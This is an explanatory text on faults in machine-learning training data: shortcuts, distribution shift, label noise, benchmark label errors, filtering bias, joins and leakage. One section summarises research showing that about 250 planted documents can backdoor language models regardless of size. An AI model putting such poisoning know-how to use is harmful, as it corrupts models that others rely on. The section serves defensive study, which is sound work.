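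To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause, Zech and colleagues assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had that rate, the network scored 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana.

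The shortcut clearly inflated the test score, but the evidence for the fall at Indiana is much weaker. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730 and overlaps the one around 0.732. In the main comparison, the network trained on both sources was the best of the three at Indiana. A hospital that bought the system because of its test score of 0.931 would still have expected too much of it.

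Data from a single hospital can carry the same risk. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were archived with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed the inversion only when they looked through the images by hand.

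Early COVID-19 detectors had even worse training data, because their developers often took the positive images from one collection and the negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the collections then predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built models this way and found that they lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image also shifted the models' predictions. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcuts as a major reason for the lack of clinically viable X-ray models a year into the pandemic.

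Careful dataset assembly seems to help prevent shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, contained differences in sharpness and contrast that revealed the label, whereas three datasets curated by medical professionals did not. Those three could still contain other kinds of shortcuts.

Testing at another hospital exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. Zech and colleagues mention pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. Many of NIH's images of the condition show the tube. A model that detects tubes might do well at every hospital that uses them to treat pneumothorax, but miss the condition in emergency patients who don't have a tube yet.

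### Data that no longer match the world

Training data can be correct and complete when someone collects them and still cause failures later. The probability of meeting an input x whose right answer is y splits into two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x).

P(x) is the mix of inputs, and P(y | x) is the relation between an input and its answer. Distribution shift can change either.

A change in the inputs does not change the correct answer for any given input. The camera shop's clear-out was one example, since it only sent the classifier more of the batteries it already misclassified. Such changes can also be gradual. The National Academies mention landscapes that change in satellite images and dirt that builds up on sensors. A sensor software update can have a similar effect suddenly.

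A change in the relation between inputs and right answers is harder to see. If a manufacturer starts selling lithium cells in a wrapper it previously used for alkaline ones, the photographs look the same but the right answer is different. The disposal chatbot has the same problem if the council stops taking vapes with household rubbish, because householders keep asking the same question but the old answer is now wrong.

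When the inputs change, the old examples are still correct and the plant needs to add new ones. When the relation changes, some old examples are in effect mislabeled, and keeping them in the training set does harm. Software that monitors only the incoming photographs may detect a change in the inputs, but it cannot detect a change in the relation.

A changed relation between images and labels can be mistaken for a shortcut, because both make a model do badly on data from elsewhere. Many of the positive training images used by DeGrave and colleagues came from scientific publications, which are more likely to show visible signs of COVID-19. In the other collection, "positive" meant a positive laboratory test, and some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs. To check whether this difference explained the drop in performance, the researchers relabeled the images, counting one as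 positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. The drop remained, so shortcuts were the better explanation.

### Why collection faults surface late

In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people developing AI for high-stakes uses such as cancer diagnosis, farming and road safety. Of these, 23 worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West African countries. The researchers use "data cascade" to mean a series of compounding harms that begins with a problem in the data. Of the interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one data cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project.

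These figures do not mean that 92% of AI projects fail, because the researchers recruited partly through personal contacts and referrals, asked specifically about data, and counted cascades ranging from wasted effort to harm to patients. The interviews are more useful as evidence about timing.

The most common kind of cascade, which 54.7% of interviewees reported, arose when models interacted with the physical world. It was also the slowest to appear, taking up to two or three years and almost always emerging after deployment. Weather could move a traffic camera enough to make a model miss violations. Models for detecting eye disease that were trained on clean images failed when there were small specks of dust. A landslide detector that compared satellite images from before and after an event could mistake new houses and roads for landslides.

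The delay had several causes. Teams had no good measure of dataset quality, so they relied on the accuracy of the whole system, which can stay high as long as the test images are as clean as the training images. Careers also depended more on model work than on data work, and deadlines left little time for checking. Almost three-quarters of the interviewees had to collect data from scratch, and many admitted they were unprepared.

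People who could spot gaps in the data sometimes see a system only after it is deployed. One interviewee's team in India had deployed a model to predict where poachers would strike when wildlife patrollers told them that the predicted locations were wrong. Most poaching attacks were missing from the data. By then, patrols risked concentrating in the wrong areas and leaving others open to poachers.

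### Planted documents

Data that developers collect from open sources such as the web may include material planted to change a model's behaviour. If the risk depends on the percentage of the data that is planted, larger training sets are safer because they dilute whatever an attacker adds.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 planted documents were enough to compromise language models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models were trained on more text, but this dilution did not protect them. The planted documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

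A percentage limit can therefore make training data seem safer than it is. Suppose a company accepts suspicious documents if they make up less than 0.001% of its training text. In the smallest model's data, 250 planted documents would exceed the limit. In the largest model's data, the limit would allow about 1,500, six times as many as an attacker needs. The number of planted documents is the better measure of risk, at least for models of up to 13 billion parameters, though many current models are much larger.

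### Whether scale and broad pretraining help

The coverage formula gives some reason to expect that larger datasets help. Among a billion independent images, a condition with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 would appear about 100,000 times. For shortcuts, however, variety should matter more than volume, because the first training step depends on a, the share of images in which the marker agrees with the label, and not on the dataset size n. Ten times as many X-rays from the same two hospitals would leave a unchanged. Images from twenty more hospitals might lower it, provided that the marker did not go with the disease there too.

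Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public vision-language models, which learn to match images with text. In one test, UrbanCars, a model must tell city cars from country cars when the background and a second object, such as a cow or a traffic light, may both point to the wrong answer. They scored each model on the combination of car, background and object that it handled worst.

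The number of parameters had a correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of image recognition, but only 0.05 with the UrbanCars score. Training set size had correlations of 0.59 and 0.41, respectively. Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. On average, the larger models scored 2.6 percentage points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 lower on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars score rose in 12 of these comparisons and fell in 13, so the effect of extra size seems to have been more unpredictable than harmful.

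They also credit curation with gains of up to 25 points. Models trained on one carefully filtered dataset averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, against 54.1% for an unfiltered dataset of similar size. But a filtered and an unfiltered dataset of about a billion images both produced averages of 62.0%, and one curated dataset of 2.5 billion images produced an average of only 49.7%. Filtering may help only when it happens to remove the misleading pattern. The largest model in the study had 3.6 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models could behave differently.

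*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on questions about images, using 124 misleading patterns from real-world data. Even the best models of the time often relied on these patterns. Fine-tuning on artificial examples helped the models with misleading patterns they had not seen before, but their overall performance fell.

The most detailed evidence on broad pretraining comes from pathology, the study of tissue under a microscope. Foundation models, which developers pretrain on large collections of images and then adapt to particular tasks, now support some cancer diagnosis. Each laboratory cuts, stains and scans tissue in its own way, which creates recognisable differences between laboratories' slides. In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) tested 20 of these models on tissue from 34 medical centres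 and found all 20 vulnerable to such differences.

According to BIFOLD, a Berlin institute whose researchers took part in the research, the hospital a sample came from could be identified from the models' features with 88% to 98% accuracy. One model that had learned to associate one hospital with healthy tissue confidently classified a clearly malignant sample as normal. Larger models with more diverse training data did better. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a correlation of 0.692 between training-data size and robustness from the same research. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* (2025) suggests that diversity matters more than volume, as the argument from the training step would predict.

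Averages can hide how strongly the source hospital affects a pathology model's handling of individual images. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) tested whether models placed each image closer to the same type of tissue from another hospital or to a different type of tissue from the same hospital. On the main dataset, the hospital mattered at least as much as the tissue for 9.2% of images in the best of 20 models and 99.3% in the worst. Yet nearly all the models could distinguish tumour from normal tissue with more than 95% accuracy, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly have separated them.

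Some results are more favourable. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, found that several foundation models were fairly robust to changes in stain and scanner, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied staining. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that further training raised ten models' average score on Kömen and colleagues' robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87, with no loss of performance on other tasks. Neither result guarantees safety when a laboratory's signature correlates with the diagnosis. If one hospital sends mostly cancers and another mostly healthy tissue, a classifier built on even a good foundation model can still improve its training accuracy by learning to tell the hospitals apart.

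## Faults in labelling

A wrongly labelled photograph can harm training even if it shows exactly what the system will encounter in use. Labels come from experts, paid crowds, existing records and other models, and the typical mistakes depend on the source.

People with technical skill can still misunderstand the material. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, examined two sets of test questions for programs that translate English questions into SQL, the database query language. Human annotators had written the reference queries. One took "K-12" to mean grades 1 to 12, although the K stands for kindergarten. Another passed latitude and longitude to a function in the wrong order. In both sets, about 58% of the faulty examples involved a limited understanding of the database, such as confusing the owner of a post with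 the people who edited it.

Crowd workers cost less, but they may follow an instruction without serving its purpose. SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, deliberately includes questions that the passage does not answer. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) traces one of them, "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", to a worker who changed "is" to "isn't" in an existing question.

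Existing records are even cheaper, but they were made for another purpose. RVL-CDIP, the standard test of document classification, consists of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, taken from an archive that tobacco companies released as a result of lawsuits. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, note that the dataset's creators never published definitions of the categories. The archive contains placeholder pages saying that an image is not available online, and most of them are labelled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified every placeholder page in the test set as an advertisement.

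Sometimes no single label is right. About 1.5% of the RVL-CDIP pages fit two or more categories, and letters are often hard to tell from memos even with written criteria. If five workers vote on such a page and split three to two, it is labelled the same way as a page on which all five agree, so the training set does not show that the workers disagreed. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) points out that methods for handling wrong labels often assume that labels are flipped at random, although people's errors are structured and predictable.

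### Random and systematic noise

Engineers call wrong labels label noise. Random noise affects cases by chance, as when a tired worker presses the wrong key. Systematic noise follows a pattern, like the battery labellers' habit of marking every AA cell as alkaline. A noise transition matrix records how often each true class receives each label:

T(i, j) = P(given label is j | true class is i).

For two classes and random noise at rate e, the matrix has rows (1 − e, e) and (e, 1 − e). Suppose that a fifth of the batteries at the battery plant are lithium, and that one battery in 400 is a lithium AA cell, which is always labelled "alkaline". Then 1.25% of lithium batteries are labelled "alkaline", while no alkaline battery is labelled "lithium". The rows are now (0.9875, 0.0125) for lithium and (0, 1) for alkaline. This matrix shows the direction of the mistake but not its cause, because it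 gives every lithium battery a 1.25% chance of a wrong label, when the real chance is 100% for an AA cell and zero for a phone pack.

Random noise in a test set makes good models look worse than they are. With two classes, a model of true accuracy a matches the given label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If a = 98% and e = 5%, this comes to 0.931 + 0.001, or 93.2%. A second model with a true accuracy of 96% would score 91.4%, so the gap between them shrinks from 2 points to 1.8. Gaps shrink by the factor 1 − 2e, and the better model still scores higher if e is below one half. The scores also vary more by chance. If each model had its own test set, telling these two apart with the same confidence would take about three times as many examples as with clean labels.

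Now suppose that 5% of cases carry the same wrong label in the training and test data, for the same reason. A model that copies the mistake scores 100% and is right 95% of the time. A perfect model scores 95%. Anyone who chose between them by test score would release the worse one. More generally, let s be the share of cases with such a label and c the fraction of those on which the model repeats it. With two classes,

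measured accuracy − true accuracy = s(2c − 1).

A larger test set does not help here, because it contains the same proportion of the same mistake. Raising c improves the score but makes the model worse, so a developer who keeps adjusting a model to raise its score may be training it to copy the labellers.

### How confident learning finds wrong labels

Checking millions of labels by hand is rarely practical, so auditors often use a trained model to flag labels that may be wrong. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes one such method, which several later audits use or test.

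The auditor first trains a model on part of the data and applies it to the rest, then rotates the parts until every example has predictions from a model that never trained on it. This matters because a model can memorise a wrong label, and *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) explains that the model's loss and confidence then no longer reveal the error.

Next, the auditor sets a threshold for each class j. It is the average probability that the model assigns to j on the nⱼ examples that carry the label j:

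tⱼ = (1/nⱼ) Σ p(j; x).

The auditor then counts an example labelled i in cell (i, j) of a table if its probability for class j reaches the threshold tⱼ. If it reaches more than one threshold, the auditor uses the class with the highest probability. Suppose the thresholds are 0.90 for lithium and 0.80 for alkaline. A photograph labelled "alkaline" with a 0.93 probability of lithium is a suspected labelling error. One with a 0.70 probability of lithium is not, even though lithium is its most probable class, because the model usually gives lithium batteries a higher probability than that.

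Scaling the table to the number of labels in each class gives an estimate of how common each kind of error is. People can then check the suspect labels, or engineers can remove those examples and retrain the model, giving extra weight to the classes that lost many examples.

### Ten well-known test sets

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) applied the method to ten datasets commonly used to compare models. Five crowd workers reviewed each label it flagged and chose between the given label, the model's alternative, both and neither. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers chose the given label. For the two largest datasets, workers checked only a sample of the flagged labels.

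| Dataset | Contents | Suspects checked | Confirmed | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs of objects | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
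| QuickDraw | Sketches | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 1,000 | 732 | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |

The average rate of label errors is 3.3%, which is a lower bound because nobody had checked the examples that the method did not flag. Experts later reviewed a sample of ImageNet images, spending 67 seconds on each, compared with five seconds for crowd workers. They found errors in 41% of the images the method had flagged and in 16% of the others, which puts the true rate for ImageNet closer to 20%. More than half of the errors in the unflagged images involved pictures that fitted two labels, so much of the increase reflects ambiguity.

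Northcutt and colleagues corrected labels in ImageNet and found that the overall ranking of 34 models hardly changed. On the mislabelled images alone, however, the ranking nearly reversed. With corrected labels, NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The researchers then removed correctly labelled images step by step to simulate a noisier dataset. When the share of images with a clearly correctable label reached about 9%, up from 2.9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

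The larger models seem to have learned the labellers' habits better, which would mean a higher c in the formula above. But how the images were selected may exaggerate the effect. The alternative labels came from a ResNet-50, and an image counted as correctable only if most workers preferred that alternative. This would favour ResNet-50 and its close relatives, and they did take the top two places.

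### What confident learning misses

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. The battery labels break this assumption. Rotating which part of the data is held out does not help, because lithium AA cells are labelled alkaline in every part. The model confidently predicts alkaline for these cells, which matches the wrong label, so the method does not flag the photographs.

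RVL-CDIP, a dataset of 400,000 pages, has the same problem. Larson and Leach found that models trained on it predicted its wrong labels with high confidence, so seven student volunteers spent about two years inspecting every page. They judged 10.5% of the labels erroneous, including 31% of those in the "letter" category. Of the pages wrongly labelled "letter" that they could reassign, 84% were memos. The model with the best published accuracy on this dataset matches 98.8% of the labels. Even if all its mismatches were on erroneous labels, it would still have reproduced an erroneous label on about 9% of pages.

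Larson and Leach also retrained models on the corrected labels and tested them on about 1,000 newer documents from other sources. Seven image classifiers gained 10.0 to 15.7 points on the newer documents, but at most 4.0 points on the original test pages. LayoutLMv3, which uses both the text and the page image, rose from 83.7% to 97.2% on the newer documents. Most of that gain came from handwritten pages, which the models trained on the old labels had usually misclassified. The original test therefore understated the harm done by the faulty labels.

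The method also raises false alarms, since workers rejected about half of the suspected label errors in the ten datasets. In experiments on CIFAR-10, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the images the method flagged did not match those whose labels people doubted.

### Audits of language-model benchmarks

Wrong labels matter more as models improve, because they come to account for most of the remaining disagreements between the model and the labels. Suppose 3% of a test set's labels are wrong, and a model disagrees with 95% of those and with 5% of the correct ones. Wrong labels then account for 37% of its apparent failures. Building a harder test from the questions that models fail concentrates these errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 40% of the labels it examined in ImageNet-Hard, a test set built this way, are wrong.

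Vendrow and colleagues cleaned parts of fifteen older benchmarks and called the results "platinum" benchmarks. They gave each question to several language models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong labels and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, models averaged 18.8 errors on 300 questions before the cleaning and 4.3 afterwards. On GSM8K, a harder set of school mathematics problems, the average fell from 10.1 to 5.2. On eight of the fourteen benchmarks that allowed the comparison, flawed questions or labels had caused more than half of the apparent failures.

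Bad labels had obscured real model failures. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it" gets full of ink. Most of the tested models, the leading ones of January 2025, misidentified what "it" referred to. Developers had stopped using some of these benchmarks because they believed the remaining errors were only label noise. The audit can also miss bad questions, because it doesn't inspect a question if every model agrees with the official answer.

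Audits of newer and harder benchmarks have found even higher error rates. Jin and colleagues examined two SQL benchmarks and found faults in 52.8% of 498 examples from BIRD and 62.8% of 121 examples from Spider 2.0-Snow. These figures include ambiguous questions as well as wrong queries. They also checked a random sample of 100 BIRD questions, corrected the 48 that needed changes, and retested 16 programs. One program, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. The old and new rankings had a correlation of only 0.32. The sample is small, but it makes sense that the rankings changed more than they did for ImageNet, where only about 3% of the images had a clearly correctable label.

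*HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of Humanity's Last Exam, cites an audit by the research organisation FutureHouse that judged about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimated error rate of 6.49% for MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. It also notes that a revision of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents, changed 28 of its 89 tasks.

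In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for questions on which stronger models are marked wrong more often than weaker ones. For each question, they fitted one curve on which the strongest models always match the official answer and another on which they never do, and flagged the question if the second curve fitted better. Using 114 models and seven benchmarks, they found that 95% of the 200 most suspicious labels were wrong, though a language model made the final judgement. Many errors came from mechanical rules, such as marking an answer correct because it met a length or format requirement. Others were carried over unchanged from older benchmarks.

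The same audit measured something close to c. One reward model, which scores chatbot answers for use in training, agreed with 78% of the detected wrong labels, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it to them, but Land and Bikel could not tell which.

Auditors sometimes disagree about which labels are wrong. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examined a test set in which people had chosen the better of two chatbot answers. Of 450 suspicious choices, one language model flagged 191 as wrong, at least two of three models flagged 118, and all three flagged only 38. The error rate for such preferences depends heavily on how strict the standard is for overruling a person's choice.

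### Whether large models tolerate wrong labels

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples to the training set for every correctly labelled handwritten digit, and the model was still more than 90% accurate. Many people have since concluded that bad labels do little harm to large models.

The arithmetic supports them for random noise. In that experiment, a random label is right a tenth of the time, so about 11 in every 101 labels for a given digit are right, while each wrong digit gets about 10. The right label is still the most common one, and a model can learn it with enough data. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*. Certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the data grow if wrong labels are spread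 evenly over the other classes and the noise rate is below (K − 1)/K for K classes. This limit is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten.

The proof assumes that wrong labels are evenly spread and that data is effectively unlimited. Rolnick and colleagues found that models needed a considerably larger training set to tolerate wrong labels. They also found this tolerance when wrong labels favoured easily confused classes, which is possible as long as the right label still outnumbers each wrong one. That condition fails at the battery plant, because every lithium AA cell carries the wrong label. The noise rate for those cells is 100%, however low it is for the whole dataset, and more photographs labelled the same way would only reinforce the mistake.

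Direct comparisons support the distinction between random and systematic errors. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a model of about 395 million parameters that sorts messages, such as support requests, into categories. Replacing 10% of the labels at random made no detectable difference, and replacing 20% lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. When the same 20% were instead changed to the category that the model already tended to confuse with the right one, accuracy fell by 7.4 points. Each figure comes from a single run, and they used the test questions to choose the confusable categories, which may have enlarged the gap. But *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training* (2026), on outlining the heart in ultrasound images, also found that systematic errors did more damage than random ones.

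*Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (2022) found that BERT, an early language model, lost only about 10% of its accuracy when 70% of its labels were random errors. On texts in Hausa, it lost up to 35% when the labels came from crude automatic rules and about half of the labels were wrong. The rule-based labels are closer to what developers often have to use.

Even random labelling errors can sharply lower a model's score when they affect nearly half the labels. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained three language models to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The models lost between 0.6 and 3.7 points when 20% of the labels were flipped. At 40%, the losses ranged from 9 points for Llama-2, the largest model at 7 billion parameters, to 37 for Qwen2, which has half a billion. Size may have helped on this task, but on questions about a passage, Llama-2 fell from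 85.7 to 52.2 at 30% noise and then scored 73.9 at 40%. These results are erratic and come from older, fairly small models, so they are weak evidence of how today's largest models would do.

### Labels written by models

Language models now write many of the labels that other models train on. Some of their errors are random, because a model may label the same item differently each time. A majority vote over several attempts removes many of these random errors. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that annotation errors can bias a study's conclusions even when accuracy and agreement between annotators are high.

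Khan and Misri's training set shows how errors can survive screening. A language model wrote messages to fit given categories. In a second pass, a model labelled each message after seeing only its text and the list of options, and the message stayed in the dataset only if this label matched the intended one. This removes careless errors but keeps any mistake that both passes make. If 5% of the original labels were wrong and the second pass repeated 80% of those mistakes, about 4% of the surviving labels would still be wrong.

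To estimate how many labelling errors remained, Khan and Misri had a second model, from another family, label the test questions. It disagreed with 3.5% of the labels. In 16 of its 33 disagreements on multiple-choice questions, it chose the easily confused category, so the remaining errors may be of the more harmful kind. On the disputed questions, the fine-tuned model agreed with the original label about 60% of the time. It may have copied the first model's errors, or the second model may have been wrong.

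A shared error does the most harm when the new model is likely to make it anyway. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) trained small models to add long numbers, partly on their own answers. The models coped with random labels in up to 80% of the new data, but did worse after training on their own mistakes than on random ones at a similar accuracy. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, also found that the structure of the labeller's mistakes mattered a great deal, as well as their number.

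Using a labeller from a different developer should reduce the overlap but will not remove it, since accurate models share mistakes even across companies. Kim and colleagues raise the same concern about using one model to judge another. A better check is a sample of labels from people who know the subject. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) proposes comparing a model's errors with the disagreements among human annotators on the same material. It attributes part of the model's error to the difficulty of the task where people make the same kind of error, and treats the rest as specific to the model.

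## Faults in cleaning, joining and reusing data

Curation, the cleaning and combining of data before training, can produce a faulty training set even from genuine records with correct labels. Curation code rarely gives an error message when it damages the data.

### Filters that remove the wrong text

Web pages contain a lot of spam, menus and machine-made lists, so developers of language models filter them before training. *AboutMe* (2024) describes two common kinds of quality filter. One applies fixed rules, and the other scores each text by its similarity to a collection the developers consider good, which for many is Wikipedia, books and news articles. The second kind gives low scores to spam, but also to good writing that doesn't resemble the collection.

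*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3 and applied it to American writing. Texts scored higher if their authors came from cities, larger schools, or areas with better education or more expensive homes.

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 filters on African American Language, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. Thirteen were more likely to remove texts in this variety than texts in mainstream white English. The paper also compared C4, a widely used web dataset, with and without its block list of offensive words. By the paper's count, the list removes about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that a classifier had identified as African American Language. However, the classifier was unreliable: native speakers found features of the variety in fewer than half of the texts they checked. Many of the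 others were search terms or rappers' names, so the 37% includes some text whose removal is no loss.

Several mild filters in a row can nearly eliminate a dialect from a dataset. If a filter keeps a fraction k_d of dialect text and k_s of the rest, it multiplies the ratio of dialect to other text by k_d/k_s. Suppose that 2% of the disposal chatbot's web text is in the local dialect, and that each of two filters keeps 20% of the dialect text and 60% of the rest. The dialect's share falls to 0.7% after one filter and 0.2% after both. The chatbot may then consistently misread householders who write in the dialect. Deas and colleagues measured datasets, not the models trained on them, so the size of the effect on a model is uncertain.

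Training without quality filters is not clearly better. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) calls their benefit an open question and notes that the creators of several large datasets did not use them. But in *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), German-language models trained repeatedly on a small, strictly filtered set of texts consistently outperformed models trained once on a larger, less filtered one. Both findings concern overall performance, which can rise while a model gets worse for speakers of one dialect.

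### Duplicates and joins

Every example counts equally in the average loss, so a photograph that appears 200 times among 10,000 examples carries 2% of the weight. If its label is wrong, it does roughly as much harm as 200 separate labeling errors that push the model in the same direction. Engineers therefore remove duplicates, and they usually remove near-copies too, because a resized or cropped picture no longer matches the original pixel for pixel.

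Removing near-copies can itself cause a fault. At the battery plant, a manufacturer's lithium and alkaline AA cells may differ only by one small word on the wrapper. A program that treats photographs of the two as copies will keep only one. If it keeps the first it finds, that will usually be the alkaline cell, because alkaline cells are more common. The lithium cell then disappears from the training set, even though it was photographed and labelled correctly.

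A join combines two tables by matching a value they share. Suppose the plant matches photographs to depot records by serial number, and a spreadsheet strips the leading zeros from one depot's serial numbers, turning "00417" into "417". None of that depot's photographs will match a record. If the join keeps only matched rows, the training set will lose all of that depot's photographs, and with them any type of battery that only that depot receives.

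A join that matches the wrong rows is harder to notice. If the plant matches photographs to labels by time and one camera's clock is an hour slow, each of that camera's photographs gets another battery's label. The joined table still has the right number of rows, and every label is a valid category. Because these wrong labels are close to random, and random noise does fairly little harm to a model, accuracy may fall too little for anyone to investigate.

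### Missing values and training-serving skew

Real tables have gaps, and most training programs need a number in every cell. Engineers fill the gaps with an average, a zero or an estimate from similar rows, a practice called imputation. The model's accuracy then depends on how often it receives a filled-in value.

Suppose the battery plant installs a scale and trains a new classifier to sort batteries into a dozen types by photograph and weight. It is 95% accurate when the weight is present and 70% accurate when it is missing. If m is the share of batteries with no weight,

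accuracy = 0.95(1 − m) + 0.70m.

The training and test data come from completed depot records, in which 2% of the weights are missing, so the test accuracy is 94.5%. In service, the weight must reach the classifier before the arm moves. At first, accuracy is the same as in the test. Then an update from the supplier slows the scale, and 20% of the weights arrive too late. The program fills in the average weight for those batteries, and accuracy falls to 90%.

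Errors have nearly doubled, from 5.5% to 10%, or from 110 to 200 an hour at the plant's usual speed. There is no error message, because the average weight is a valid number. Repeating the held-out test would not reveal the problem either, because the stored records still lack only 2% of their weights and the classifier would score 94.5% again.

Training-serving skew is a difference between how engineers prepare inputs for training and how the live system prepares them. It can arise whenever different programs prepare stored tables and live inputs, even if both programs follow the same written description.

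Changes of unit cause a similar problem. An alkaline AA cell weighs about 23 grams and a lithium one about 15. Suppose the classifier has learned to treat any AA cell below 19 as lithium, and the scale starts reporting milligrams. Every AA cell now reads well above 19, so the lithium ones go into the shredder again. An operator would hardly notice, because the share of batteries that the arm removes as lithium falls only from 20% to 19.75%. If the scale had switched to kilograms instead, every AA cell would have read below 19, and this safer mistake would have been much easier to see because the lithium bin would have overflowed within hours. A schema check, which compares each field with its expected type and range, could catch either change.

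The supplier in this example had no reason to know that a classifier depended on the unit. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023) lists 18 recurring problems based on 37 interviews with practitioners, and traces most of them to a lack of suitable tools, organisational difficulties or gaps in developers' knowledge.

Engineers also decide how much each source should count. If a source makes up a share s of the data and gets w times the weight of everything else, its share of the training becomes

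ws / (ws + 1 − s).

The chatbot's developers might give the council's leaflets ten times the normal weight because they are the most relevant text. If the leaflets make up 1% of the data, they then account for 9.2% of the training. An out-of-date leaflet gets the extra weight too, so its old rule may outweigh several newer, correct web pages.

### Data leakage

Data leakage occurs when training or test data contain information that will not be available in real use. It makes the test score too high, so a system can perform worse than expected even if its live inputs are as planned. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) distinguishes eight types of leakage, from textbook errors to open research problems.

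Duplicates across the split are among the simplest. If a fraction d of the test examples also appear in the training set, and the model has memorised them, a model with true accuracy a will score

d + (1 − d)a.

With d = 20% and a = 85%, the score is 88%. Splitting the data by photograph can have much the same effect if each battery appears in several photographs. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study of tissue samples that aimed to predict gene mutations in new patients but included the same patients in both its training and test sets.

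Preprocessing data before splitting it into training and test sets leaks information less obviously. Suppose a researcher has 10,000 measurements from each of 100 patients, all random numbers unrelated to the disease. By chance, about 20 of the measurements will have a correlation of 0.3 or more with the diagnosis. If the researcher picks those 20 using all the patients and then sets some patients aside for testing, the model will seem to predict the disease in the test patients, because their data was used to choose the measurements. Imputation can leak in the same way if the filled-in values draw on test rows, and oversampling (copying examples of a rare class) can put copies of one example in both the training and test sets.

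Some input features contain the answer the model is supposed to predict. One study that Kapoor and Narayanan discuss predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. The same thing would happen at the battery plant if workers put a red sticker on each lithium cell before photographing it. This kind of leakage also damages the model itself, because it learns to rely on the sticker, which batteries on the belt don't have.

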